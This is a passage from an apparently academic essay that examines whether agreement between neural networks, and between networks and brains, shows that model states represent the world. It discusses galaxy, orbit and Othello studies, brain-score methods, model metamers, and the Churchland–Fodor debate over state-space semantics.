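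Another difficulty is that most of the models had hardly encountered galaxies in training. Their agreement therefore can't come from learning the same statistics about galaxies, as one version of the data-statistics reading would have it, but they can't have learned to track redshift either. More probably, features useful for everyday photographs, such as size, brightness and texture, also vary with the physical properties of galaxies. If so, the shared structure comes partly from the galaxies chosen for the test, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* would lead us to expect.

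In all the models, the direction for mass was related to the direction for redshift, a pattern that came from the choice of galaxies and does not hold for galaxies in general. Borrell and colleagues attribute it mainly to what telescopes can detect: distant galaxies look faint, so the sample includes only the brightest of them, which tend to be the most massive. The probes were trained on the same sample, so the relation may come from the probes rather than the models.

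*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares some of its authors, gave 36 models observations of the same galaxies from different sky surveys. All 139 comparisons showed more agreement about neighbours than shuffled data did. However, larger models did not agree more once the researchers controlled for model width and family. Most of the agreement also remained after they statistically removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so the models share more about these galaxies than those three properties.

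Duraphe and colleagues trained probes on one survey and applied them to another. They measured success by $R^2$, which is negative when estimates are worse than always guessing the average. Within a survey, the average $R^2$ for redshift was 0.50. Across surveys, $R^2$ was negative for all 31 pairs of representations, with a median of −1.43, although every pair showed significant agreement about neighbours. They conclude that two representations can organise galaxies in similar ways without encoding physical properties in the same way.

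That conclusion is right, but the shared structure could still contain information about redshift even when $R^2$ is negative. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 1, 2 and 3, and a probe from another survey gives 4, 5 and 6. The probe gets the order and the differences right, but every estimate is too high by 3, so $R^2$ is $1 - 27/2 = -12.5$. A uniform shift in the representations between two surveys would be enough to cause such a failure, while leaving all the distances between the galaxies' representations unchanged. The failed transfers therefore leave open whether redshift helps to explain the agreement. They do show that agreement about relations does not determine which value a given position stands for, and Premise 3 would have to supply that.

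### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, researchers know every hidden variable. Ramidi and Scharp therefore propose generating pictures, sounds and descriptions from one simulated world and checking whether separately trained models recover its structure. Zimmermann and colleagues had taken an early step toward such a test with data generated from ten hidden variables.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts its data well must have learned the process that produces them. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

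Next they trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and sun's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's estimates were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its estimates in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different false law each time. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. The same method recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

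The data may explain part of this failure. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the attraction between planets, so the recorded positions contained very little information about the planet's mass. But they did show the distance between planet and sun, and three of the five formulas did not include distance. The network apparently learned to continue orbits without learning a single rule that explains them, much as Kepler described the planets' paths before Newton explained them.

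A second experiment used the board game Othello, in which the hidden variable is the arrangement of pieces and the data are lists of moves. The researchers trained five designs of network to predict the next move. They then gave each network small new tasks in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board that results from a list of moves $x$, and $\hat{m}(x)$ the label that the network predicts. They measured two probabilities over many such tasks:

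$$P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad P\big(\hat{m}(x) \neq \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

A network that generalises by the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels when the boards differ. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. For this design, learning to predict moves did not improve generalisation by the board, and it made the network worse at distinguishing different boards.

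The networks seemed to generalise partly according to which moves were legal. All five designs were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained some of the networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained errors but still allowed the right set of moves. The networks therefore tended to capture the information needed to predict the next move more than the full state of the game.

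This supports the data-statistics reading, with two reservations. First, which moves are legal is a fact about the board, so the networks were following a coarse property of their simulated world. Second, the experiment tested how networks learn new tasks, not whether their similarity structures match. Vafa and colleagues also discuss earlier studies in which probes could read the board from the internal vectors of such networks. They reply that if several descriptions of the game can be read from the same vectors, a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. This is an experimental version of Fodor's problem, with *this board* and *some board that allows these moves* as the rival contents.

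### Convergence on mistakes

Errors should be better evidence than successes of whether the shared structure comes from the world or from the training data. If models agreed only when they were right, the world would be a natural explanation for their agreement. Huh and colleagues found something like this pattern in image models, where strong models resembled one another more than weak ones did.

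Edamadaka and colleagues found the same pattern for familiar materials, where weak models differed from one another, but not for unfamiliar molecules. Almost all the models performed poorly on these molecules, yet contained nearly the same information. They seem to have shared an incomplete representation that left out what large and complex molecules require. By measures of overall layout, the models agreed more about these molecules than about the materials they represented well. The models grouped according to network design, so design is the most likely common cause of this agreement.

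For language models, shared errors can also come from shared text. If most web pages on a topic repeat a myth, a good predictor of web text must often predict the myth, and two good predictors will agree on it. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements, but only if the training data are sufficiently complete and varied. They also expect larger models to reflect the social biases in the data more accurately, not to remove them. By their own account, growing agreement between language models can mean growing accuracy about what people write, including what people get wrong.

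Models that give the same wrong answer may not share a mistaken representation. Web text contains corrections as well as myths, and a model that predicts each in the contexts where it appears may well distinguish them internally. To show that models converge on an error, researchers would have to find things that differ in the world but that models represent similarly because the training data conflates them.

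### Five claims about convergence

Ramidi and Scharp argue that discussions of the platonic representation hypothesis run together five separate claims.

1. *Representational alignment*: embeddings of different languages and modalities have a common structure.
2. *Convergent alignment*: the amount of common structure is growing.
3. *Alignment accuracy*: the common structure represents the world accurately.
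4. *Increasing accuracy*: this accuracy is growing.
5. *The platonic claim*: the common structure represents the fundamental structure of reality.

All the other claims presuppose a common structure. Convergence does not imply accuracy, because models could grow more alike while sharing a false picture. Accuracy could also increase without convergence, if the shared structure improved while the amount that models share stayed the same. Ramidi and Scharp accept representational alignment, reject the platonic claim, and take no position on the other three claims.

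The argument from convergence has a gap, because Premise 1 states only convergent alignment, while Premise 2 requires something like alignment accuracy. The argument does not need the stronger platonic claim, since a state could represent dogs even if dogs are not fundamental constituents of reality. Ramidi and Scharp's objections to the platonic claim therefore damage the argument only if they also count against accuracy.

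English and Portuguese models place the word for "dragon" near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and we would expect image models to place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters. Since there are no dragons for these models to track, their agreement must come from what people have drawn and written. But if human depictions can lead models to place dragons similarly, they could do the same for dogs, and agreement about dogs would then be weaker evidence that the models track dogs.

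Secondary qualities, which depend on how we perceive things, are a less damaging case. Ramidi and Scharp recall John Locke's experiment of warming one hand and cooling the other before putting both in the same lukewarm water, which then feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Models might share a structure for "hot" and "cold" that reflects our senses more than the water. But whether water is warmer or cooler than a hand is also a fact about the world, though not a fundamental one, so models could still be accurate about it.

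Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" raises a deeper problem. In Ramidi and Scharp's version, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition has two parts and mentions a date. But "green" needs the same kind of definition if we start with "grue" and "bleen", which is "grue" with the two colours exchanged. A thing is then green if it is grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then. Whether a word looks simple therefore depends on the vocabulary we start with. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that many of our ordinary categories could look as odd as "grue" from the standpoint of fundamental reality.

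Premise 2 faces a problem because all existing data fit *green* and *grue* equally well, so agreement between any number of models cannot decide between them. Huh and colleagues might appeal to the simplicity bias of neural networks, but what is simple for a network depends on its design and on how its inputs are coded, and networks share much of both. Their agreement on *green* could then reflect a shared preference. That preference may well be a good one, but the agreement does not justify it.

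Ramidi and Scharp also stress that people record data to suit human senses. Ordinary cameras capture light with wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres, mostly from human eye level, and image compression discards detail that people tend not to notice. People with the same senses also write the captions, so pictures and text are less independent than they appear. Ramidi and Scharp add that all our data come from Earth, and ask whether an alien intelligence's representations would match ours.

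A selective record can still be accurate. A camera that ignores infrared light, for example, records real differences in visible light. Human-centred data limit what models could share about the world, but they don't show that the shared part is false. The galaxy studies partly test this, because infrared pictures and spectra record information that human vision doesn't. However, Borrell and colleagues converted the infrared measurements into three-colour pictures so that models trained on ordinary photographs could process them. The comparison with spectra avoided that problem and still showed the trend.

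### Would a more modest hypothesis survive?

A defender can reply that Ramidi and Scharp attack a claim that Huh and colleagues don't need. The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues concerns a statistical model of the events that generate observations, which need not be fundamental. Drawing a dragon and deciding where to point a camera are both events in the world, so a model of everything that generates our pictures and texts should include them.

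This reply answers most of the objections, but it also makes the hypothesis compatible with nearly every result that seemed to be evidence that the shared structure is not the world's. The process that generates a sample of galaxies includes the limits of the telescope, so a correct model of the sample should link mass with distance. A computer program calculates the energies of materials in the data, so a correct model should include the program's errors. Unless researchers state in advance which events count, they could describe agreement on any regularity as agreement about what generated the data.

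The simulated orbits are harder to accommodate. The process that generated the observations was known, and the network predicted them almost perfectly without learning to generalise by that process. A network can model the statistics of observations without modelling what generates them, because different processes can produce nearly the same observations. This difference is hidden in Huh and colleagues' idealised world, where every observation matches exactly one event. Without that one-to-one match, even the modest hypothesis needs evidence beyond good prediction and agreement.

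As Landau and Keren observe, the comparison with convergent realism makes it hard to settle for the modest reading, which in any case offers little support for Premise 3. A captioned photograph of a dog depends on the dog, the camera, the photographer's decision to take the picture and the writer's choice of words. Together, these may well explain why an image model and a language model agree, but that explanation gives no reason to pick out the dog as what the models' states represent.

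## What does agreement between models and brains add?

Photographs and captions both reflect what people notice, so either dogs themselves or human habits could explain why an image model and a language model agree about dogs. Brains seem to offer a more independent comparison. People learn to see from the light that reaches their eyes rather than from web pages, and their visual systems evolved long before anyone took a photograph. If networks also resemble brains, quirks of internet data are a less likely explanation for the agreement, which would support Premise 2.

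Brains might also support Premise 3. If any physical states have content, states of human brains do, since people can think about dogs and can mistake a fox for one. This suggests a way to assign content to a network's states without first settling what content is:

1. Some states of the human visual system represent definite things, such as dogs or faces.
2. Some networks have a similarity structure like that of the human visual system.
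3. If a network's state has the same place in the shared structure as a brain state, the two have the same content.

Conclusion: some states of these networks represent dogs or faces.

Like the argument from convergence, this one is a reconstruction.

### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. In people, they mostly measure brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. In animals, they can use electrodes to record from single neurons or small groups of neurons.

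The more common method is linear prediction. Let $X$ hold the network's vectors for a set of images and $Y$ the brain's responses to them. The researchers look for the table of weights $W$ that minimises

$$\|Y - XW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the fit less likely to follow noise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to images they left out of the fit, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. This correlation is often called a brain score.

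The other method is RSA, which compares the two sets of distances between items and has no weights to fit.

Linear prediction and the comparison of distances can disagree completely. Suppose a network has one unit that is 1 for animals and 0 for everything else, and another that measures background brightness from 0 to 10. A dog on snow is at (1, 10), a wolf at night at (1, 0) and a lorry on snow at (0, 10). A voxel's response is 1 to both animals and 0 to the lorry. Weights of 1 on the first unit and 0 on the second predict this response perfectly. But the dog's nearest neighbour is the lorry in the network and the wolf in the voxel's responses, and the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.

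Linear prediction thus allows the two systems to weight features differently, and allows the network to contain any amount of information that the brain lacks. RSA ignores rotations and the number of units, but it requires the same features to dominate both systems, which can be too strict. *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features more strongly because those features are simpler or more common in the data, which could distort comparisons with brains.

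Brain recordings are also noisy, so researchers often report scores relative to a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that any model could reach with those recordings.

### From monkeys to hundreds of models

The modern work began with object recognition. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of computer-generated objects from eight categories, such as faces and chairs, against unrelated backgrounds. Among thousands of small networks, those that classified the objects more accurately also predicted the recordings more accurately. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.55 for randomly chosen networks and 0.78 for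 networks optimised for classification.

They then built a larger network and tuned it on different objects. It predicted 48.5 per cent of the variance that was not noise, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every object did worse. IT cortex therefore does more than sort objects into these categories, and the network captured some of the rest.

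A decade later, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models with human visual cortex. Training images made the largest difference to how well a model predicted brain activity. Many models with different internal representations predicted it about equally well, which led Conwell and colleagues to suspect that the usual comparison methods are too flexible. If so, accurate predictions cannot show which of these representations the brain shares.

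### Language models and visual cortex

The most surprising agreement is between visual cortex and models trained on text. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used brain recordings from eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs from the COCO collection. Five people had described each photograph. The researchers passed these descriptions through MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a single vector, and averaged the five vectors for each photograph. The averaged vectors matched activity across higher visual areas, both by RSA and by linear prediction.

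The fitted model also worked on new sentences. Doerig and colleagues compared its predictions for sentences about people and sentences about places, and the predictions differed in brain areas already known to respond more strongly to one or the other. They also worked in the opposite direction, predicting a caption vector from brain activity and looking up the nearest of 3.1 million captions. The caption they found often described the picture accurately.

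In control tests, whole captions matched brain activity better than lists of object categories did, and better than the average of the vectors for their separate words. But word order made little difference, since MPNet gave scrambled captions nearly the same vectors (an average correlation of 0.91). So the match seems to depend more on which words occur together in a description than on grammar.

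Doerig and colleagues trained a network on about 48,000 photographs to predict vectors representing their captions. It matched higher visual areas better than the same network trained to name object categories. It also did better than 13 other vision models, most of which had been trained on over a million images, although its advantage over one of them was not significant in one region.

Doerig and colleagues suggest that language models match the brain because they have learned the statistical regularities of the world from text. However, each caption was written by a person who had looked at the photograph, and whose visual system had already picked out, say, a dog and ignored most of the grass. MPNet had also been fine-tuned to give similar vectors to different captions of the same COCO picture, so its training rewarded it for keeping what human observers agree on. The match may largely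 reflect similarities between the people who wrote the captions and the people whose brains were recorded. Doerig and colleagues also acknowledge that participants, who had to remember the pictures, may have silently described them.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that machine-written captions often match the brain better than human ones. Machine captions don't come from an individual observer, but they still reflect human habits of description, because captioning systems generally learn from descriptions that people wrote.

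Simple text statistics can correlate well with brain activity. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) compares models with brain activity for concepts. In the brain's language network, GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur together, correlated more strongly with brain activity than more powerful text-only models did. Text-only models also had significant correlations in the visual network. Since GloVe contains little beyond co-occurrence statistics, its success fits the data-statistics reading at least as well as the world-tracking one.

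### Dimensions that networks share with brains

The link between convergence and brains is most direct in work by Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They asked whether the features that networks share with one another are also the ones they share with brains. They divided each layer of many vision networks into independent dimensions, over 200,000 in total, and measured how well other networks could predict each one:

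$$\text{universality}(d) = \text{median}(r_{d,1}, \ldots, r_{d,m})$$

Here $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation between the values of dimension $d$ for a set of photographs and the values predicted from network $j$. If three other networks predict a dimension with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its universality is 0.8. Brain similarity is the average correlation when the values are instead predicted from the visual cortex of each of eight people.

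Most dimensions were specific to one network and were not very similar to the brain. More universal dimensions tended to be more similar to it. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 among networks that differed only in their starting weights, 0.65 among different designs and 0.68 among different training tasks. Part of this correlation arises because the dimensions along which the photographs vary most tend to be more universal. Controlling for this reduced the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these resembled the brain much less, so the images and the basic design of the networks cannot explain the whole effect.

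*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whole models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both monkey IT cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and human similarity judgements (0.76).

These results support Premise 1 by showing that the similarities among vision networks are not just an accident of how engineers build them. They are weaker evidence for determinate content. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five most universal dimensions, its RSA score with the brain did not fall and on average slightly improved. Five dimensions may separate people, animals, food and sports, but they are unlikely to capture the difference between dogs and dog-like foxes. Koepke and colleagues similarly found that three axes account for most of the agreement between image and language models, as measured by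 CKA. Brains surely represent finer differences than these, but the comparison with fMRI probably misses them. If it does, a match between a network and the brain can't show that the network represents them too.

Chen and Bonner mention that the dimensions may correspond to the real causes of images, such as objects and materials, or may be an efficient way to encode the statistics of natural images. These explanations are close to the world-tracking and data-statistics readings, and adding brain data has not decided between them. Chen and Bonner also warn that universality alone means little, because networks trained only to count red pixels would share a red-pixel-counting feature.

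### Changing size and training images

Most comparisons use existing models that differ in several ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, varying their size, amount of training and type of training image. They compared the models with brain recordings from fMRI and from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when responses occur.

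Training raised the average brain score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Having about fifty times as many parameters raised the average only from 0.096 to 0.107. The model's early layers best predicted early brain responses, and its late layers best predicted later ones. Agreement with early visual areas appeared quickly in training, while agreement with the prefrontal cortex, which processes visual input later, took much longer.

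To test how the choice of training images affects similarity to the brain, Raugel and colleagues trained three models of the same design on 10 million pictures each. They used ordinary photographs for one, satellite pictures for another and microscope pictures of cells for the third. All three became more like the brain during training, but the model trained on photographs reached the highest similarity scores, even in the first visual area of the cortex.

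This design holds the model fixed and changes the data, as a test of the rival explanations should, but the result is difficult to interpret. The satellite and cell images don't isolate the effect of human photographic habits, because they also show different things, or the same things from far above. The participants also viewed ordinary photographs during the recordings, so two of the three models had to process unfamiliar images. Agreement with the brain apparently depends on having seen the kinds of scene that people see. We would expect this if models and brains track the properties of those scenes, and also if both absorb their statistics.

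### The platonic hypothesis and language in the brain

Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) turned their idea into predictions and checked them against 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used linear prediction. If larger size, more training tasks and more kinds of data bring models closer to reality, and brains also represent reality, then each of these changes should make models more similar to brains.

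López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports the hypothesis. Several studies found higher brain scores for larger models. Evidence on whether training on more tasks helps was mixed. One study found that training models to follow varied instructions raised scores by an average of 6 per cent, while another found no gain after controlling for model size. Models trained on several kinds of data usually scored higher than text-only models, although in one study the advantage did not extend to visual areas.

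The advantage of larger models may come partly from the method. In a study included in the review, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Longer vectors give a regression more numbers to combine, which can improve its fit, much as greater width inflates CKA scores before calibration.

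Another problem is that language studies usually use human-made texts as stimuli. Several studies recorded people as they read a chapter of *Harry Potter* or listened to *The Little Prince*. If a model's representations of these stories match a brain's, the match cannot come from both tracking wizards or a prince on an asteroid, because these don't exist. Both may represent general things that exist outside fiction, such as people and places, but they are also responding to the same words, which a human author arranged to produce certain thoughts in human readers.

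One finding does strengthen the case for comparing models with brains. Hosseini and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that a language model trained on 100 million words, closer to the amount a child hears, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. So the match does not depend on internet-sized data, though the smaller model still learned from text written by people.

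### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* explains that a network can predict brain activity because of its design, its training or the flexibility of the fit. Only some of these reasons are related to shared content.

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) questioned the popular explanation that language models match brains because both predict upcoming words. They found that skill at predicting words was not the best guide to which representations matched the brain. They suggested that language models contain a wide range of linguistic features, from which a regression can select those that fit the brain recordings. If so, a match doesn't show that the model organises those features as the brain does.

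Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a more basic problem. Brain recordings change slowly, so measurements close together in time look alike. If researchers randomly assign neighbouring measurements to the fitting and testing data, a regression can do well just by exploiting closeness in time. With such a split, a feature that encoded only this closeness predicted brain recordings better than language models did. Sentence length and position explained the success of untrained models. With a stricter split, simple features such as these, together with fixed vectors for individual words, still explained much of what trained models predicted. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, extended this criticism to further recordings.

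Even when models are fitted and tested on properly separated data, the best-fitting model may not have the right representation. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests this using people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. It generates artificial choices from a known model, refits all the candidates to those choices and checks whether the known model fits best. Sometimes another model fits better. The data are behavioural, but the fitting uses the same kind of linear transformation as many brain studies. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly to predict activity in early visual areas. They found that accurate prediction did not require the step-by-step hierarchy that many researchers had thought explained it.

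Defenders have good replies to part of this. The confounds that Feghhi and colleagues identified concern connected sentences and passages, not thousands of unrelated photographs. Doerig and colleagues used RSA without fitted weights for their main model comparisons, and Chen and Bonner got similar results when they matched dimensions one to one. For language, two studies in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues found that some agreement remained after they removed the effects of simpler properties. The shared structure is therefore probably real, but these replies don't show that it is detailed enough to identify what a state represents. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard that requires a model to match a brain's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

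### Do better models become more like brains?

The platonic hypothesis predicts that more capable models should agree more with brains, as Yamins and colleagues found. But Linsley and colleagues (2023) report in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* that newer image classifiers became worse at predicting activity in inferotemporal cortex as they approached and passed human accuracy on ImageNet. Training networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do improved the match to the brain.

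One reply is that ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure of ability. A classifier can improve by using textures or backgrounds that happen to correlate with a label, and Huh and colleagues predict convergence only for systems that do well on many tasks. Raugel and colleagues found small but steady gains in larger models trained without labels, which fits this reply. But accepting the reply also means accepting that getting more answers right does not by itself lead a network to represent objects as a primate brain does.

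*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human fMRI recordings and found another gap. By RSA, the networks could fully match early visual areas, but not higher ones, for pictures of real objects. For artificial objects, they could not fully match either set of areas, although the brain processes both kinds of object with the same circuits. If brains and networks shared a general way of representing objects, we would expect it to extend to unfamiliar ones. These were older networks, so newer ones may do better.

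### Images that only the network treats alike

Most comparisons use ordinary pictures. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather et al., 2023) looks for differences that such pictures would not reveal. A model metamer is an artificial stimulus that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural one. To make one, the researchers record a layer's vector for a photograph, then adjust the pixels of a noise image until it produces almost the same vector. Later layers then respond to the two images in nearly the same way.

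If people's visual systems ignored the same differences as the network, people should recognise the metamer too. People often recognised metamers for early layers, but those for late layers of many networks looked to them like meaningless patterns. The results for sounds were similar. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers as well, so networks seem to vary in which differences they ignore.

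A match on ordinary photographs may not be enough to transfer content from a brain state to a network state. Suppose both states occur for photographs of dogs and their neighbours match across thousands of photographs, but the network state also occurs for patterned images that no person would call a dog. On the simple causal view from Fodor's problem, the brain state might mean *dog* and the network state *dog or one of these patterns*. A comparison limited to ordinary photographs could not reveal this difference.

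Defenders may reply that the metamer fools the network. People make mistakes too, and someone with poor eyesight can still think about dogs. This is a fair point, but calling the network's response a mistake already assumes that its state means *dog*, which the agreement with brains was supposed to establish.

Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised more of the metamers when the networks had been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Training can therefore narrow the gap between networks and people, and researchers can use metamers to measure whether it is closing. Still, the test shows that two systems can agree closely on natural images and differ widely in which other inputs produce the same internal states as those images.

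### How independent are brains?

Although human brains were not trained on the internet, people produced most of it, so a language model may match a human brain because its training data came from people. In that case, the model largely acquired the similarity from people rather than developing it independently.

The test images are a second shared cause. Doerig and colleagues, Chen and Bonner, and Raugel and colleagues all used brain responses to COCO photographs, which show mostly everyday objects and scenes. When a collection is full of people, animals and food, those groups dominate any similarity structure, in a network or a brain. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, for example, pictures with people or animals seemed to account for much of the match in one visual region.

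Monkeys are a better comparison in this respect because they don't produce the photographs or captions used to train networks, so their influence on the training data can't explain why networks predict responses in monkey IT cortex. Yamins and colleagues used computer-generated objects on random backgrounds, so the usual links between objects and settings can't explain the match either. Researchers still chose the categories, but the match is good evidence that networks and primates share some visual structure because both must recognise objects despite changes in position, size and angle.

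However, the same evidence makes it harder to transfer content from brains to networks. The objects included planes, and a laboratory monkey presumably doesn't know what a plane is. If a network's states match a monkey's as well as a person's, the argument would assign them the content *plane* based on the match with the person, and perhaps *long thing with flat projections* based on the match with the monkey. One could reply that IT cortex represents only shape in both species, and that people understand planes with other parts of the brain. But then the network's states would have only content about shape, which is much less than the argument was meant to establish.

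### What do brain states represent?

The argument assumes that we know the content of the brain states that researchers compare with networks. These states are patterns of activity in a few hundred voxels of a person's visual cortex. It is less obvious that such a pattern is about a dog than that the person's thought about a dog is, plausible as the latter may be.

Neuroscientists disagree about the function of the fusiform face area, even though it is one of the best-studied brain regions. It responds more strongly to faces than to most other things. Nancy Kanwisher and others think it is specialised for faces. Isabel Gauthier and others argue that people use it to tell apart similar members of any category they are expert in, and that faces stand out because nearly everyone is an expert on them. Doerig and colleagues could predict this region's preference for people from sentences alone,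 but the prediction would have been the same on either account. The same dispute would therefore arise about a network that matched the region perfectly.

Raugel and colleagues define representation as "linearly readable information", meaning anything a weighted sum of the activity can recover. This definition does not help show that content is determinate, because it allows one pattern to represent a dog, an animal, fur and a bright background at once, and the pattern cannot misrepresent any of them. The definition is useful for measuring brains, but it is the engineering sense of representation applied to neurons. Raugel and colleagues say that the nature and semantic structure of the brain's representations remain open questions.

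Someone who follows Quine would go further and deny that even human states have determinate content. Most people will find that hard to accept, but rejecting it doesn't make the argument work. Anyone who holds that a person's state represents planes while a monkey's matching state does not must appeal to something besides their shared structure, such as what the person has learned about planes or how the person uses the state. A network would need something comparable for its state to represent planes, and brain scores don't measure whether it has that.

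## Can similarity structure alone settle what a state represents?

Comparing networks with brains could at best pass content to the networks from brain states, which must already have it. On a more ambitious view, a state gets its content solely from its place in a similarity structure. Philosophers argued over this view in the 1990s, using networks with only a handful of units.

### State-space semantics

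The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that the closer two concepts are in that space, the more similar their meanings. He illustrated this with a space of faces, whose axes stand for features we use to tell faces apart. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called the view state-space semantics and argued against it in 1992.

On this view, they argued, two people have the same concept only if they have the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. If one of your axes stands for the width of a nose, one of mine must too. But whether two axes stand for the same property is a question about content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The difficulty is obvious when networks differ in size, because three axes can't be matched one-to-one with ten.

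Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same pattern of distances to the other points, so there is no need to compare axes. They developed this proposal in a 2000 journal article.

To test the idea, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of measurements of light at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different sense organs, they coded these measurements as 12 decimal numbers, as 96 binary digits, or as bumps of activity across groups of units. A fourth coding left out the measurements and gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627.

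Each network had three hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden layers by correlating the distances between samples, much as in RSA. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same coding of the light and above 0.8 between networks with different codings. In a second experiment, networks with the same coding but 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93, so researchers can use this method to compare networks of different sizes.

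The experiment is weaker evidence that different senses lead to the same structure. The three codings of the light arranged the samples similarly even before training, with a correlation of nearly 1 between the decimal and bump codings. The list numbers were a better test of independence, but in the second experiment, networks trained on them had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on light. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to shorter training. Even the list numbers carried information about colour, because the list had all the reds first, then the yellows, and so on.

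All the networks also learned to produce the same five labels. In the second experiment, distances in the hidden layer had an average correlation of only 0.23 with distances between the light measurements, so much of the shared structure probably came from the labels.

### What the distances leave out

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's study a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that he had confused two kinds of space. An axis in a semantic space stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, while an axis in a neural space is a neuron. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, and Churchland had given no argument that states with matching positions in such spaces also match in content.

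Fodor and Lepore gave an example of two concepts that have the same position on every axis they share but seem to differ in content. Suppose my space has only three axes, for hardness, colour and weight, and you place rocks exactly where I do on all three. But your space also has an axis for how alive things are, on which you place rocks above turtles. Churchland had suggested comparing spaces of different sizes by finding the smaller one inside the larger. By that test our concepts of rock match, although they seem very different.

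This example counts against Churchland's suggestion more than against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all the distances. If you think rocks are livelier than turtles, you probably represent rocks as closer to animals than I do, which lowers the correlation between our spaces. But how high must the correlation be for us to share a concept? Someone who has never heard of Guadalajara has no opinion on how far it is from Nebraska, but can presumably still think about Nebraska. Fodor and Lepore called this kind of difficulty the collateral information problem, and *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* traces it to the different histories people may have.

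They also doubted that similar content could replace identical content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it would be false to say that a person in a coma is dead. A similarity of 0.9 between two states therefore doesn't establish when either state would be correct, as determinate content requires.

Churchland came to accept that the axes of a semantic space get their content from causal connections with the world. Fodor and Lepore asked why, in that case, a causal connection with dogs could not give a state the content *dog* directly, whatever its position. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this question by ignoring the axes, but their criterion then refers to nothing outside the networks. Suppose the distances between states in a network trained to recognise five musical instruments happen to match those in a network that sorts five colours. By their criterion, the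 state for violins in one might represent the same thing as the state for red in the other.

### Why any set of things can have any structure

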